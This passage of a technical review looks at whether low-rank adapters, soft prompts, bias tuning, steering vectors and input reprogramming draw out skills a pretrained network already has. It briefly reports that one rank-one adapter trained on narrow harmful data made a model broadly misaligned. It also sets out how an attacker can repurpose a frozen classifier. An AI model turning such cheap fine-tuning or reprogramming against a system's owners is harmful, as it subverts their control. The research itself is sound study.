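Recovering up to 50% of the gap is weaker evidence for this than recovering 95%, because the 50% figure describes the best cases and part of the gap may come from answer format. In toy models, Donoway and colleagues found that learning a format produces a brief early effect distinct from gaining the capability. Recovering 95% of the gap is harder to explain by format alone, at least on tasks where full fine-tuning improves more than the format.

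A low n₀, like a low d90, is hard to interpret without the value for a skill that the model certainly lacks. *Bits That Count* (2026) addresses this problem with experiments that control how much the model knows about a task beforehand. It measures the generalizable information that training extracts from the data, rather than counting parameters, and finds that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less of this information than teaching does to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out much of the model's best performance.

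### Rank-one adapters for reasoning

The experiments on GPT-3 used fairly simple tasks. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) asked whether rank one was also enough for long mathematical and scientific reasoning. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model that had not been trained as a reasoning model, and trained it on 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, which had. They put a rank-one adapter on each of seven matrices in every layer, for a total of 448 adapters, and compared the result with full fine-tuning.

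The table converts their accuracy scores into numbers of problems solved. AIME is a competition for strong high-school students, MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | Problems | Untuned | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 7 | 15 | 18 | 73% |
| MATH500 | 500 | 417 | 455 | 461 | 86% |
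| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 97 | 115 | 117 | 90% |

The gaps are small in absolute terms, so the percentages are less precise than they look. On AIME, solving one more problem would change the recovered share of the gap by nine percentage points.

Ward and colleagues infer that small, rank-one changes can elicit most of the new capabilities of reasoning models. However, they compared their rank-one model with one they had fully fine-tuned on the same kind of small training set, not with a model like R1 that had gone through large-scale RL. They acknowledge that models trained on more data probably contain circuits that theirs lack. The experiment therefore shows that a rank-one change recovers most of what training on 1,000 solutions can add.

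It also doesn't show that the adapter was too small to hold what it learned. The adapter had nearly 10 million parameters, just under 0.03% as many as the model. The training solutions came to about 10 million tokens, so there was roughly one trained parameter per token. Ward and colleagues didn't run the same training on an untrained network or an invented task.

They examined what the adapter had learned. A rank-one adapter produces one number per token at each matrix, so they could record all 448 numbers and find the text on which each was largest. A language model then summarised the pattern for each. One of the 448 components responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they start to check their work. Others responded to mathematical variables or to the numbering of positions in molecules. According to the summaries, 22% of the components had a single clear meaning,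 about the same share as ordinary neurons in the model.

These patterns fit the idea that the adapter picks up signals the pretrained network already computes, since a component can only respond to something present in its input. But that input may include changes made by earlier adapters, and a correlation with certain words doesn't show what a component does. Ward and colleagues tried to steer the model with the adapter's directions, but the results were inconclusive. Visible effects took more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then tended to write "Wait" and backtrack. Removing components gave clearer results. The model still beat the untuned one without its adapters on the attention matrices, but when it lost those on the other matrices, which process each token separately, it did poorly on all three benchmarks and worse than the untuned model on one.

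### Why the size of the model matters

Pretraining matters in a related comparison of small and large models. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on R1's solutions. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance with as few as 29 solutions. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, although their loss on held-out solutions fell.

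A larger model might learn more from the same examples only because training can change more parameters. To check this, the researchers also trained a rank-one adapter on the 32-billion-parameter model. The adapter had about 10 million parameters, which is 0.03% as many as the model it was trained on and far fewer than the 1.5 billion in the smallest model, but it still produced a substantial improvement. The researchers concluded that the number of trainable parameters doesn't explain why larger models learn more, and that general reasoning may already be partly latent in them.

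The small models' results make this more convincing than a match with full fine-tuning alone would. They became better at predicting the text of R1's solutions without solving more problems, so learning to imitate that text was not enough. The large model must have had something the small ones lacked. Training on 29 solutions also limits what the model could have learned in a way that an adapter with 10 million parameters does not.

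The larger model may have been better at learning from few examples, or known more of the mathematics that R1's solutions rely on, without already having the finished skill. Small models may also need shorter and simpler examples. Comparing models of different sizes can't separate these explanations, because pretraining a larger model improves all of these abilities together.

### Low-rank adapters with reinforcement learning

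A low-rank adapter can improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model if earlier training has prepared the model. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) started from a Qwen model of that size that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1. They trained LoRA adapters on it with RL, mostly at rank 32, and rewarded correct answers along with features such as format or length. They compared the results with models from other teams, which had used RL to train every parameter of the same starting model.

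On six reasoning benchmarks, the starting model averaged 41.2%. The five main Tina models reached 48.2% to 50.6%, compared with 41.6% to 48.7% for their fully trained counterparts. The best model could be trained and evaluated for about $9. Wang and colleagues evaluated all the models with the same software and settings, which removes one common source of error.

But they used the same benchmarks to choose the best saved version of each Tina model and to report its score. This matters because scores varied a lot during training. The best model scored 50.6% after 450 steps and 43.1% after 500. Its 17 saved versions averaged 46.0%, a gain over the starting model about half as large as the one reported.

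The choice of saved version affects the gap recovered even more for the Tina model whose fully trained counterpart, DeepScaleR, was the strongest. Full training had raised the score to 48.7%, and the best of ten saved Tina versions reached 48.4%, recovering 95% of the gap. The last version recovered 40%, and the average of all ten recovered only 17%. Some of the decline from the best version to the last may be real, since long training can damage a model, but choosing when to stop requires testing on a separate set of problems.

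The ratio of the adapter's gain to the gain from full training is meaningless for the best Tina model. Its fully trained counterpart improved on the starting model by only 0.4 points, so the ratio exceeds 2,000%, which mainly shows that the full run was a poor reference.

Wang and colleagues also tried ranks of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The best scores ranged from 47.0% to 48.9%. Scores varied more than that between saved versions of a single model, so the experiment can't show whether rank mattered. Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (*Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, 2026) later trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with LoRA and RL for less than a day on one graphics processor. They found that success depended critically on both the adapter's capacity and the starting model.

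Wang and colleagues explain their results by proposing that LoRA quickly learns the format of reasoning that RL rewards and leaves the model's knowledge largely intact. They note that the format reward and answer length often reached a turning point during training, with the best score at or shortly before it, while the accuracy reward had no matching turning point. This timing is suggestive, but a run that rewarded format alone would have tested the explanation more directly, and they did not include one.

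Even if the explanation is right, it applies to a model that had already learned from R1. The adapter may have brought out reasoning that the model learned in DeepSeek's earlier training, so Tina can't show that the reasoning came from pretraining. A claim that a skill was latent therefore needs to specify which model it was latent in.

### One matrix or three attention heads

Other experiments have adapted even fewer matrices. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, found that training a single rank-one adapter on a narrow set of harmful examples was enough to make a model broadly harmful. A rank-one adapter on one of GPT-3's attention matrices would have 24,576 parameters, compared with nearly 10 million in the rank-one reasoning adapter. In a related experiment, Soligo and colleagues used rank-one adapters in nine layers of a 14-billion-parameter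 model.

In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) improved models without training any parameters, by removing attention heads (the separate units that make up each attention layer). In each of three models with about 3 billion parameters, they searched for up to three heads whose removal raised the score on a task. They chose the heads on one set of problems and measured the gain on another.

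Removing heads raised the arithmetic score of one model, SmolLM3, from 70.4% to 83.5%. Gains in the other eleven combinations of model and task ranged from 1.3 to 6.3 points, and most were below 3. Nguyen and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to show how removing a head can improve performance. Training on two conflicting tasks can concentrate in a single head a feature that helps the first task and hurts the second. Removing that head then improves the second task but worsens the first.

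There is a good case that the change was too small to contain the skill. Even with a thousand heads to choose from, specifying three of them takes only about 27 bits, far too few to describe how to do arithmetic. The 13 extra points must therefore have come from computations that SmolLM3 could already perform but that other heads were disrupting. However, the model solved most of the arithmetic problems before the change, so this is evidence about a skill it used unreliably rather than one that was completely hidden.

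## Training only a prompt or only the biases

LoRA changes the weight matrices inside a network. Other restricted fine-tuning methods keep those matrices fixed and train only extra input, only the biases, or only the final layer. Because each method acts in a particular place, researchers can sometimes work out which of the network's computations it leaves unchanged. They can then defend step 2, the claim that the update could not have carried the skill, without relying on the update's size.

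### Where each method acts

A language model turns each token into a vector called an embedding. Each layer adds its results to each token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. In attention, a token receives more of another token's value when its query better matches that token's key. The output layer then turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

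A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors placed before the embeddings of the real text. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, instead trained a key and a value for each extra position in every layer. Bias-only tuning trains only the biases, which are constants already in the model's layers. Single-vector training adds the same trained vector to every token's residual stream after a chosen layer.

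The table counts the trained parameters for GPT-2 Medium, one of the models Li and Liang used. The model has about 355 million parameters, 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

| What is trained | Calculation | Trained numbers | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector after one layer | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.0003% |
| Soft prompt of 20 vectors | 20 × 1,024 | 20,480 | 0.006% |
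| One vector after every layer | 24 × 1,024 | 24,576 | 0.007% |
| Rank-one LoRA, query and value matrices | 24 × 2 × 2,048 | 98,304 | 0.03% |
| Prefix of 5 positions | 5 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 | 245,760 | 0.07% |
| All biases | (24 × 11 + 1) × 1,024 | 271,360 | 0.08% |
| Output layer | 50,257 × 1,024 | 51,463,168 | 14.5% |

The parameter count for prefix-tuning includes only the parameters left after training. Li and Liang found that training the prefix directly was unstable, so they trained a smaller matrix and a feedforward network that generated the prefix from it, then discarded the network. The count after training is smaller, and it is the right one for step 2 because it limits how much the finished update can contain.

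### Prompt tuning and the size of the model

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained soft prompts for five sizes of T5, a family of Google models that read one text and write another. They tested the prompts on SuperGLUE, a set of eight difficult language-understanding tasks. Full fine-tuning did better on the smaller models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. At 11 billion parameters, prompt tuning matched even a model fully fine-tuned on all eight tasks together. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to these methods, also gives about 10 billion parameters as the size at which prompt tuning becomes comparable to full fine-tuning.

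The standard prompt had 100 vectors, but the largest model did well with just one. Lester and colleagues suggest that a larger model needs less signal to produce a given behaviour. This fits the idea that the prompt elicits a skill the model already had, since a larger model has probably learned more of each task in pretraining. But a prompt of the same length contains more parameters in a larger model, since one vector has 512 numbers in the smallest T5 and 4,096 in the largest.

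Another of their experiments shows how a prompt can fail for reasons unrelated to skill. T5 was originally pretrained only to fill marked gaps in text, so it had never had to continue an ordinary sentence. Prompt tuning was unreliable on these original models. On many tasks the mid-sized ones never produced a valid answer and scored zero, which a tester might have taken as evidence that they lacked the skill. Lester and colleagues suspected that full fine-tuning could easily override the gap-filling habit but a prompt could not. They trained the models for another 100,000 steps, a tenth of the original number, to continue ordinary text, and prompts then worked reliably at every size.

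The trained prompts also worked on data they had not been trained for. A prompt trained to spot duplicate questions in QQP scored 76.3% on MRPC's news sentences, compared with 73.1% for full fine-tuning on the same questions. A prompt trained on SQuAD beat full fine-tuning by 12.5 points on questions from school textbooks, although it did slightly worse on two of the six other datasets. This transfer suggests that the prompts did not mainly store peculiarities of their training sets. The real words closest to the trained vectors often included the names of the possible answers, so some of the vectors may only indicate which answers the model can choose from.

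Li and Liang's results were more mixed. Prefix-tuning with 0.1% of the parameters was about as good as full fine-tuning at making GPT-2 describe tables of data in words, but it fell behind at making BART summarise news articles. Its score for overlap with reference summaries was 35.05 with 0.1% of the parameters and 36.05 with 2%, compared with 37.25 for full fine-tuning. Li and Liang point to several differences between the tasks, including that the summarisation dataset had about four times as many examples.

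### Biases and the size of the dataset

Dataset size also mattered when Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained only BERT's biases. The table orders their results for the smaller BERT by number of training examples. "Frozen" means they trained only the new classification layer, and the frozen score is the untuned score used to calculate the gap recovered.

| Task | Examples | Frozen | Biases only | Full fine-tuning | Gap recovered |
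|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 56.9 | 72.3 | 70.5 | 113% |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 81.1 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 118% |
| STS-B | 7,000 | 71.4 | 89.2 | 88.9 | 102% |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 31.9 | 58.8 | 56.4 | 110% |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 81.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 | 101% |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 68.7 | 90.2 | 90.7 | 98% |
| QQP | 364,000 | 62.4 | 84.0 | 87.1 | 87% |
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 42.4 | 81.4 | 83.5 | 95% |

Bias-only tuning did at least as well as full fine-tuning on all five tasks with fewer than 100,000 examples and worse on the three larger ones. The tasks differ in more than size, but the researchers saw the same reversal when they varied the amount of SQuAD data. One explanation is that a large dataset teaches things the model didn't learn in pretraining, and that full fine-tuning can learn more of them. Matching full fine-tuning on a few thousand examples therefore can't show that tuning the biases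 would be enough for everything the task involves.

Training some biases can change which tokens the model attends to, as well as making existing signals stronger or weaker. The attention score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key. Adding a constant vector to every key changes all of a token's scores by the same amount, which cancels out when the model converts scores into shares of attention. Adding a constant vector to every query changes the scores by different amounts, depending on each key, so the shares change. Consistent with this, training left the key biases unchanged, while the query biases were among those that changed most. Training only the query biases and those in the middle of each feedforward part, 0.04% of the parameters, gave an average score of 81.1, compared with 82.4 for training all the biases.

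### One vector for mathematical reasoning

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method on harder problems. The researchers added one vector after every layer and trained the vectors with RL, for a total of 131,072 trained parameters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

| Model | Untuned | One vector per layer | Rank-4 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Gap recovered by the vectors |
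|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 | 100% |

When they trained and tested on MATH's competition problems, the vectors recovered between 80% and 116% of the gap. They conclude that RL amplifies reasoning skills that the pretrained network already has. But this conclusion rests on what they call a working assumption, that an added vector can only amplify existing features, not create new ones. This assumption is step 2 again, and the experiment doesn't test it. The later layers are nonlinear, so shifting their input can switch units on or off as well as scale them.

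The near-zero scores before tuning also make the gap hard to interpret. Sinii and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model put it in a box, a piece of mathematical formatting. A base model that solved a problem but didn't box the answer got no credit, so some of the 73-point gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B may have come from learning to use the box.

In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector in one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector added after the last layer closed more than half the gap to full training, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. No later layer processes this vector, so it can only make some tokens more likely than others. It mainly made the model begin its answer with "To".

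The researchers then put "To" at the start of the untuned model's answers. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain and so more than a third of the gain from full training. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 takes about 17 bits, too few to teach the model any mathematics, so this part of the gain must be elicitation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector favoured "Step" but closed only a modest part of the gap.

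Part of the rest was related to randomness in how the models picked tokens. No single-layer vector matched a full set of vectors when the models sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities, but several did when the models always chose the most likely token. A vector that shifts probability toward the most likely tokens can raise a model's score without improving its mathematics.

Sinii and colleagues also moved trained vectors between related models. A full set of vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. The figure was 55% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 74% for Llama. The vectors could work in both versions only if the same directions had similar effects in each, which suggests that those directions date from the versions' shared pretraining. This transfer is better evidence of elicitation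 than the number of trained parameters is. However, vectors from the mathematics version of the larger Qwen made the instruction-tuned version of that model worse.

### A new word

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) added a made-up word to the vocabulary of Mistral 7B Instruct and trained only its embedding, which has 4,096 numbers. A user could then include the word in a prompt to ask for a particular kind of answer. One such word meant "under 50 words" and another meant "suitable for young schoolchildren".

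With the first word, the average answer fell from 303 words to 53. A rank-8 LoRA with 3.4 million parameters did worse because the adapted model often repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Park and colleagues hadn't tuned the LoRA's training settings, so the comparison is weak evidence about LoRA.

When they also gave the untuned model the plain-English instruction they had used to generate the training examples, its answers averaged 55 words. On a ten-point scale of how child-friendly the answers were, the untuned model scored 3.0 by itself, 6.1 with the second new word and 6.9 with the plain instruction. The model could therefore already do both tasks when asked clearly, which is more direct evidence that it had the skills than the size of the embedding is. Both tasks are matters of style, though, and most harder skills have no such simple instruction.

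### What a prefix cannot change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, offered a reason to think that prompts can only elicit. Suppose token i gives a share Aᵢⱼ of its attention to token j. A prefix with one position takes a share aᵢ of that attention, and the rest shrinks in proportion:

A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − aᵢ) · Aᵢⱼ

If a word gave 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention to three other words, a prefix that takes half leaves 30%, 15% and 5%. The first word still gets twice as much as the second. If tᵢ is the original output of the attention head and v is the prefix's value vector, the new output is

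t′ᵢ = aᵢ · v + (1 − aᵢ) · tᵢ

The prefix moves every output towards the same vector v, and the text affects only how far each output moves. Full fine-tuning can change the queries, keys and values, so it can make the model attend to different words.

Petrov and colleagues illustrated this with a small transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) that they had pretrained to sort digits in ascending order. To write the first digit of its answer, the model had learned to attend to the smallest digits in the list. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but prefix-tuning failed because the model kept attending to the smallest digits. They also found that training equally few of the model's own parameters can be enough to learn a new task, so the small number of parameters does not explain the failure.

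They concluded that prefixes can elicit or combine skills from pretraining but can't teach completely new behaviour. If that held generally, any skill a prefix brought out would have to rely on attention patterns the network had already learned, which would supply step 2.

The equations assume that a layer's input from the text stays the same, which in a deep network is true only of the first layer. By the second, the prefix has changed the tokens' vectors, so their queries and keys can change too. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes, especially longer ones, can significantly change the attention patterns of large models. It still found that prefix-tuning performed badly, and concluded that fixed attention patterns were not the cause. The two accounts may partly differ in what they count as a change, since attention that moves to the prefix alters the overall pattern even if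 the proportions within the text stay the same.

### Prompts that can approximate any function

However, in the 2023 paper, Petrov and colleagues also designed a transformer in which the prompt contains the whole task and the frozen network only looks up the reply. The prompt is a single trained vector that determines the reply to every possible one-token input. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, and the replies to tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 should be 3, 1, 4 and 2. The vector is then (3/4, 1/4, 4/4, 2/4), and the network looks up the entry for whichever token it receives.

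Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a frozen transformer with suitably chosen weights can approximate any continuous function if it receives the right prefix. One attention head is enough, though greater precision requires a longer prefix. For functions that turn one whole sequence into another, the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the sequence's length, according to *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025).

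This is consistent with the equations for a one-position prefix. When a prefix has many positions, each token divides its attention among them according to how well it matches their keys. The keys can mark different regions of the possible inputs, and the values can hold the right output for each region. A long enough prefix therefore works like a lookup table, with attention blending the nearest entries.

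The theorem guarantees that some choice of weights has a suitable prefix for each function, but not that the weights of GPT-2 or Llama do. *Ask, and it shall be given* also proves only that some transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. Other fixed weights limit what any prompt can do. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) describes small datasets that a one-layer transformer can't memorise with any prompt.

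Experiments on trained networks have also found limits to what prompt tuning can do. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) used a network pretrained to predict flips of coins whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. The new task had only two possible coins. Soft prompts improved the predictions but couldn't make them optimal, whereas changing the weights let the network adapt more flexibly. A prompt acts much like a record of earlier flips, which can make the network favor one chance of heads but not two separate ones.

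The theorem therefore means that an update being only a prompt does not show that the model already had the skill, since a prompt can encode the task itself. The question remains open for each model. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves a similar result even for an attention layer with random weights. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), however, prefix-tuning an untrained GPT-2 barely beat always giving the most common answer. Li and Liang also cite a 2020 experiment in which a frozen language model reproduced arbitrary sentences, each from its own trained vector.

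Researchers can measure what a particular prefix does. When Petrov and colleagues examined trained prefixes, they found that the division of attention among the prefix positions stayed nearly constant whatever the input. That division would have to vary with the input for a prefix to work as a lookup table, so these prefixes probably weren't working as tables. Petrov and colleagues also softened their original claim about prefix-tuning, from "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning in an earlier abstract to "potentially less expressive" in the later version.

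### Training only the output layer

The output layer acts after all the other layers, so it can't affect how the model processes the text it has already read. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues used this to define superficial knowledge as whatever changing the output layer alone can add. They trained the output layers of Llama 2 base models to reproduce the token probabilities of Llama 2's chat versions.

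Adapting the output layer removed all unsafe responses on Chen and colleagues' safety test but was only partly successful on GSM8K. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, closing 53% of the gap to the chat version's 23.0%. The 13-billion-parameter model rose from 6.6% to 22.6%, closing 62% of the gap to its chat version's 32.4%. In one example, the adapted model set out a shopping problem correctly, step by step, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Chen and colleagues conclude that mathematics needs deeper changes than a new style.

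Even the half that the output layer recovered involved more than style. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so a different first word changes what the inner layers compute afterwards. The adapted model began its solution with "To find the total cost", which led it to work through the problem in steps. The last-layer vector similarly made Qwen begin with "To".

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that a skill can be easy to reach without being reachable through the output layer, and they see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can read off a model's final vectors. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, the resulting program was neither short nor accurate. In Llama-2-7B, the output layer has 131 million weights, over a thousand times as many numbers as a typical soft prompt. Elsewhere in their study, a program of 4,358 bits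 raised the accuracy of Olmo3-32B on GSM8K to 72.2%.

The objection is right about the inference from failure. If an output layer can't produce correct sums, the necessary change lies further inside the network, but it might still be very small. None of this shows that Llama 2's base models could already do the remaining arithmetic, because the chat versions had gone through extensive further training and may have learned some of it there.

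## Repurposing a frozen network through its inputs

A soft prompt makes a frozen language model do a task with text. Reprogramming makes a frozen network do a different kind of task by changing only its inputs and how its outputs are interpreted. For example, it can make a photo classifier count squares, though nobody trained the classifier to count. These experiments therefore test whether doing a task with unchanged weights is enough to show that a network already had the skill.

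### One pattern around every image

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, wanted to know whether an attacker could put someone else's network to a new use. They took six classifiers trained on ImageNet, which give every photograph a probability for each of 1,000 labels. For each network and task, they trained a single pattern and used it as follows:

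1. Place a small image from the new task in the centre of an empty image of 299 × 299 pixels.
2. Fill the border with the trained pattern, which is the same for every image.
3. Run the result through the frozen classifier.
4. Convert the classifier's label into an answer with a fixed table. In the counting task, "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

The pattern is

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

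W has one number for each pixel and colour channel. M is 0 in the centre and 1 in the border, so multiplying the two entry by entry keeps the pattern off the small image. The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1. If x is the small image on its empty background, y is the right answer and h(y) is the ImageNet label that stands for it, training chooses W to minimise

−log p(h(y) | x + P) + λ‖W‖²

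The first term is small when the classifier gives the right label a high probability, and the second penalizes large values in W. For 28 × 28 pixel digits, the border has 3 × (299² − 28²) = 265,851 trained values.

The table gives accuracy in percent on test images. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Shuffled MNIST applies the same random rearrangement of pixels to every digit image.

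| Network | Counting | MNIST | Shuffled MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MNIST, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 69.1 | 45.4 |
| Inception V4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 66.8 | 18.6 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 96.8 | 67.2 | 11.4 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 62.1 | 10.3 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 63.0 | 17.6 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7 | 95.0 | 97.2 | 58.6 | 93.3 |

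Counting was easier than it sounds because the squares were identical and sat on a 16-position grid. Only 58,650 different images were possible, and training on Inception V3 used 20 million draws from them. An image's total brightness also reveals the count. The digits are a better test because the pattern was not trained on the test images.

Elsayed and colleagues point out that the pattern could not reprogram a linear network. The output of such a network is the sum of a term that depends on the image and a term that depends on the pattern, so any preference the pattern created for one label over another would be the same for every image. Reprogramming therefore has to rely on the network's nonlinear operations, through which the pattern can change how later layers respond to the image.

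### What the untrained networks show

Shuffling the digits' pixels hardly changed the accuracy of reprogramming. This removes the edges and curves that digits share with the photographs in ImageNet, so Elsayed and colleagues concluded that transfer of knowledge from photographs did not explain their results.

The CIFAR-10 results fit that conclusion. CIFAR-10 photographs are much closer to ImageNet than digits are, but the reprogrammed networks did only about as well as typical fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. The reprogrammed networks should have done better if the pattern had made good use of what the classifiers had learned about animals and vehicles. Part of the shortfall may come from the arbitrary label table, which forced the pattern to turn the network's evidence for a cat into a high score for an unrelated label.

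However, pretraining made a difference. With random weights, five of the six networks scored below 50% on MNIST, and four of those were within ten percentage points of chance. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) quotes a later summary by Zheng and colleagues that reprogramming "usually fails when applied to untrained networks". But theorems show that it can work on some networks with random weights.

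Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the random networks may have done poorly simply because their weights were badly scaled, so that signals grew or faded through the network. They could not tell whether no good pattern existed for these networks or training just failed to find one. The comparison was also uneven, because the patterns for the two deeper untrained ResNets were trained on only a fifth as many images as those for their trained counterparts. However, the pattern for the untrained Inception V3 was trained on nearly as many images as the one for the trained version, and it still reached only 45%.

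The most informative case is the untrained ResNet V2 50, which reached 93.3%, within two points of its trained version. That architecture could therefore reach almost all of its digit-reading performance without pretraining. This is less surprising given that the pattern has more than four times as many trained values as MNIST has training labels, and that Li and colleagues needed only 750 trained coordinates to reach 90% of the full score with an untrained fully connected network.

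### Closed models and speech models

Adding a pattern to an image's pixels requires continuous inputs, but text is made of discrete tokens. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) extended the method to text by training a function that converts the new task's inputs into token sequences for the classifier. In one version, the attacker has no access to the classifier's internals and trains the function with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct predictions.

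*Transfer Learning without Knowing* (Tsai, Chen and Ho, 2020) also reprogrammed models using only their inputs and outputs. Such methods estimate which way to adjust the pattern by changing it slightly and seeing how the output probabilities change. On three medical tasks with little data (classifying autism, diabetic retinopathy and melanoma), results were comparable to reprogramming with full access to the model. Researchers have also used ImageNet networks to classify DNA sequences and the sentiment of text.

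*Voice2Series* (Yang, Tsai and Chen, 2021) applied the idea to a speech model that recognises spoken commands. They trained an input transformation so that the frozen model could classify time series (sequences of measurements such as sensor readings). The published abstract reports results on 22 tasks and an average improvement of 1.72% in accuracy over the best earlier methods. *Model Reprogramming* (2022), a survey, reports that Voice2Series matched or beat the best earlier results on 19 of 30 datasets.

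Yang and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the reprogrammed model's error. The bound is the sum of the model's error on its original speech task and a measure of how far apart the network's features for the two kinds of data remain after reprogramming. This supports the idea that a better speech model makes a better starting point, but an upper bound can't show that a poor or untrained speech model would fail.

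### A language model that forecasts

*Time-LLM* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a frozen Llama model with 7 billion parameters to forecast quantities such as electricity use and road traffic. The system cuts past measurements into short patches and turns each patch into a mixture of "text prototypes", vectors built from the embeddings of real words. An English prompt before the patches describes the dataset, the task and statistics such as the trend. A trained linear layer then converts Llama's output vectors into a forecast. The input and output layers together have fewer than 6.6 million trained parameters.

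On eight long-range forecasting datasets, Jin and colleagues' Llama-based system had an average squared error 1.4% lower than that of PatchTST, a transformer designed for time series. With only 5% of the training data, its error was over 20% lower. They attributed the low-data results to "successful knowledge activation" in Llama. They also found that the system performed 14.5% better with all 32 of Llama's layers than with only the first eight. They measured the size and speed of a version without Llama, but left it out of their table comparing the errors of different versions.

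Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested whether Time-LLM and two similar systems that use GPT-2, CALF and OneFitsAll, needed their language models. They either removed the language model or replaced it with one small untrained layer (an attention layer or a transformer block), and trained the rest of the system as before. They compared each system with its three simpler versions on 13 datasets using two measures of error, which gave 26 comparisons per system. At least one simpler version beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. Training Time-LLM on weather data took 3,003 minutes, compared with about two minutes for the simpler versions.

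Comparing Time-LLM with the best of three alternatives gives the alternatives three chances to win. In the same table, the version with Llama removed beat Time-LLM in 16 of the 26 comparisons, tied in one and lost in nine. The scores also depend on the replication. Tan and colleagues used the original code and settings, but their Time-LLM had a higher squared error than the published version on all eight datasets used to test the original. The best simpler version beats the published errors on only two of the eight. Still, it is fairer to compare versions run under the same conditions, and doing so gives little sign that Llama helped.

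Tan and colleagues also tested CALF with random weights in its language model, and this version did best more often than the pretrained one. But they trained the random model from scratch, while the pretrained one received only a LoRA adapter. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey that calls the evidence mixed, warns that changing other parts of a system along with the language model makes it impossible to isolate the value of pretraining. In a cleaner comparison from Tan and colleagues' table, where the pretrained and random models both stayed frozen, the pretrained weights did better in 14 of 16 cases, by about 3% at most.

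### Replies to the ablation

Later papers disagree about the negative result. *Chronicle* (2026) cites it as a reason to train one model on both text and time series from scratch. *Context-Aware Probabilistic Modeling with LLM for Multimodal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) repeated the tests on a new forecaster and credited pretrained knowledge with part of that forecaster's performance.

The largest reply is by Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*. They argue that earlier tests used too little data and often only a model's first few layers. They trained on 55 datasets together, using all of GPT-2's layers, and tested on ten of those datasets and seven others not used in training. The table counts the datasets on which each version had the lower squared error when GPT-2 was frozen.

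| Comparison | Ten familiar datasets | Seven unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 beats random GPT-2 | 10 | 7 |
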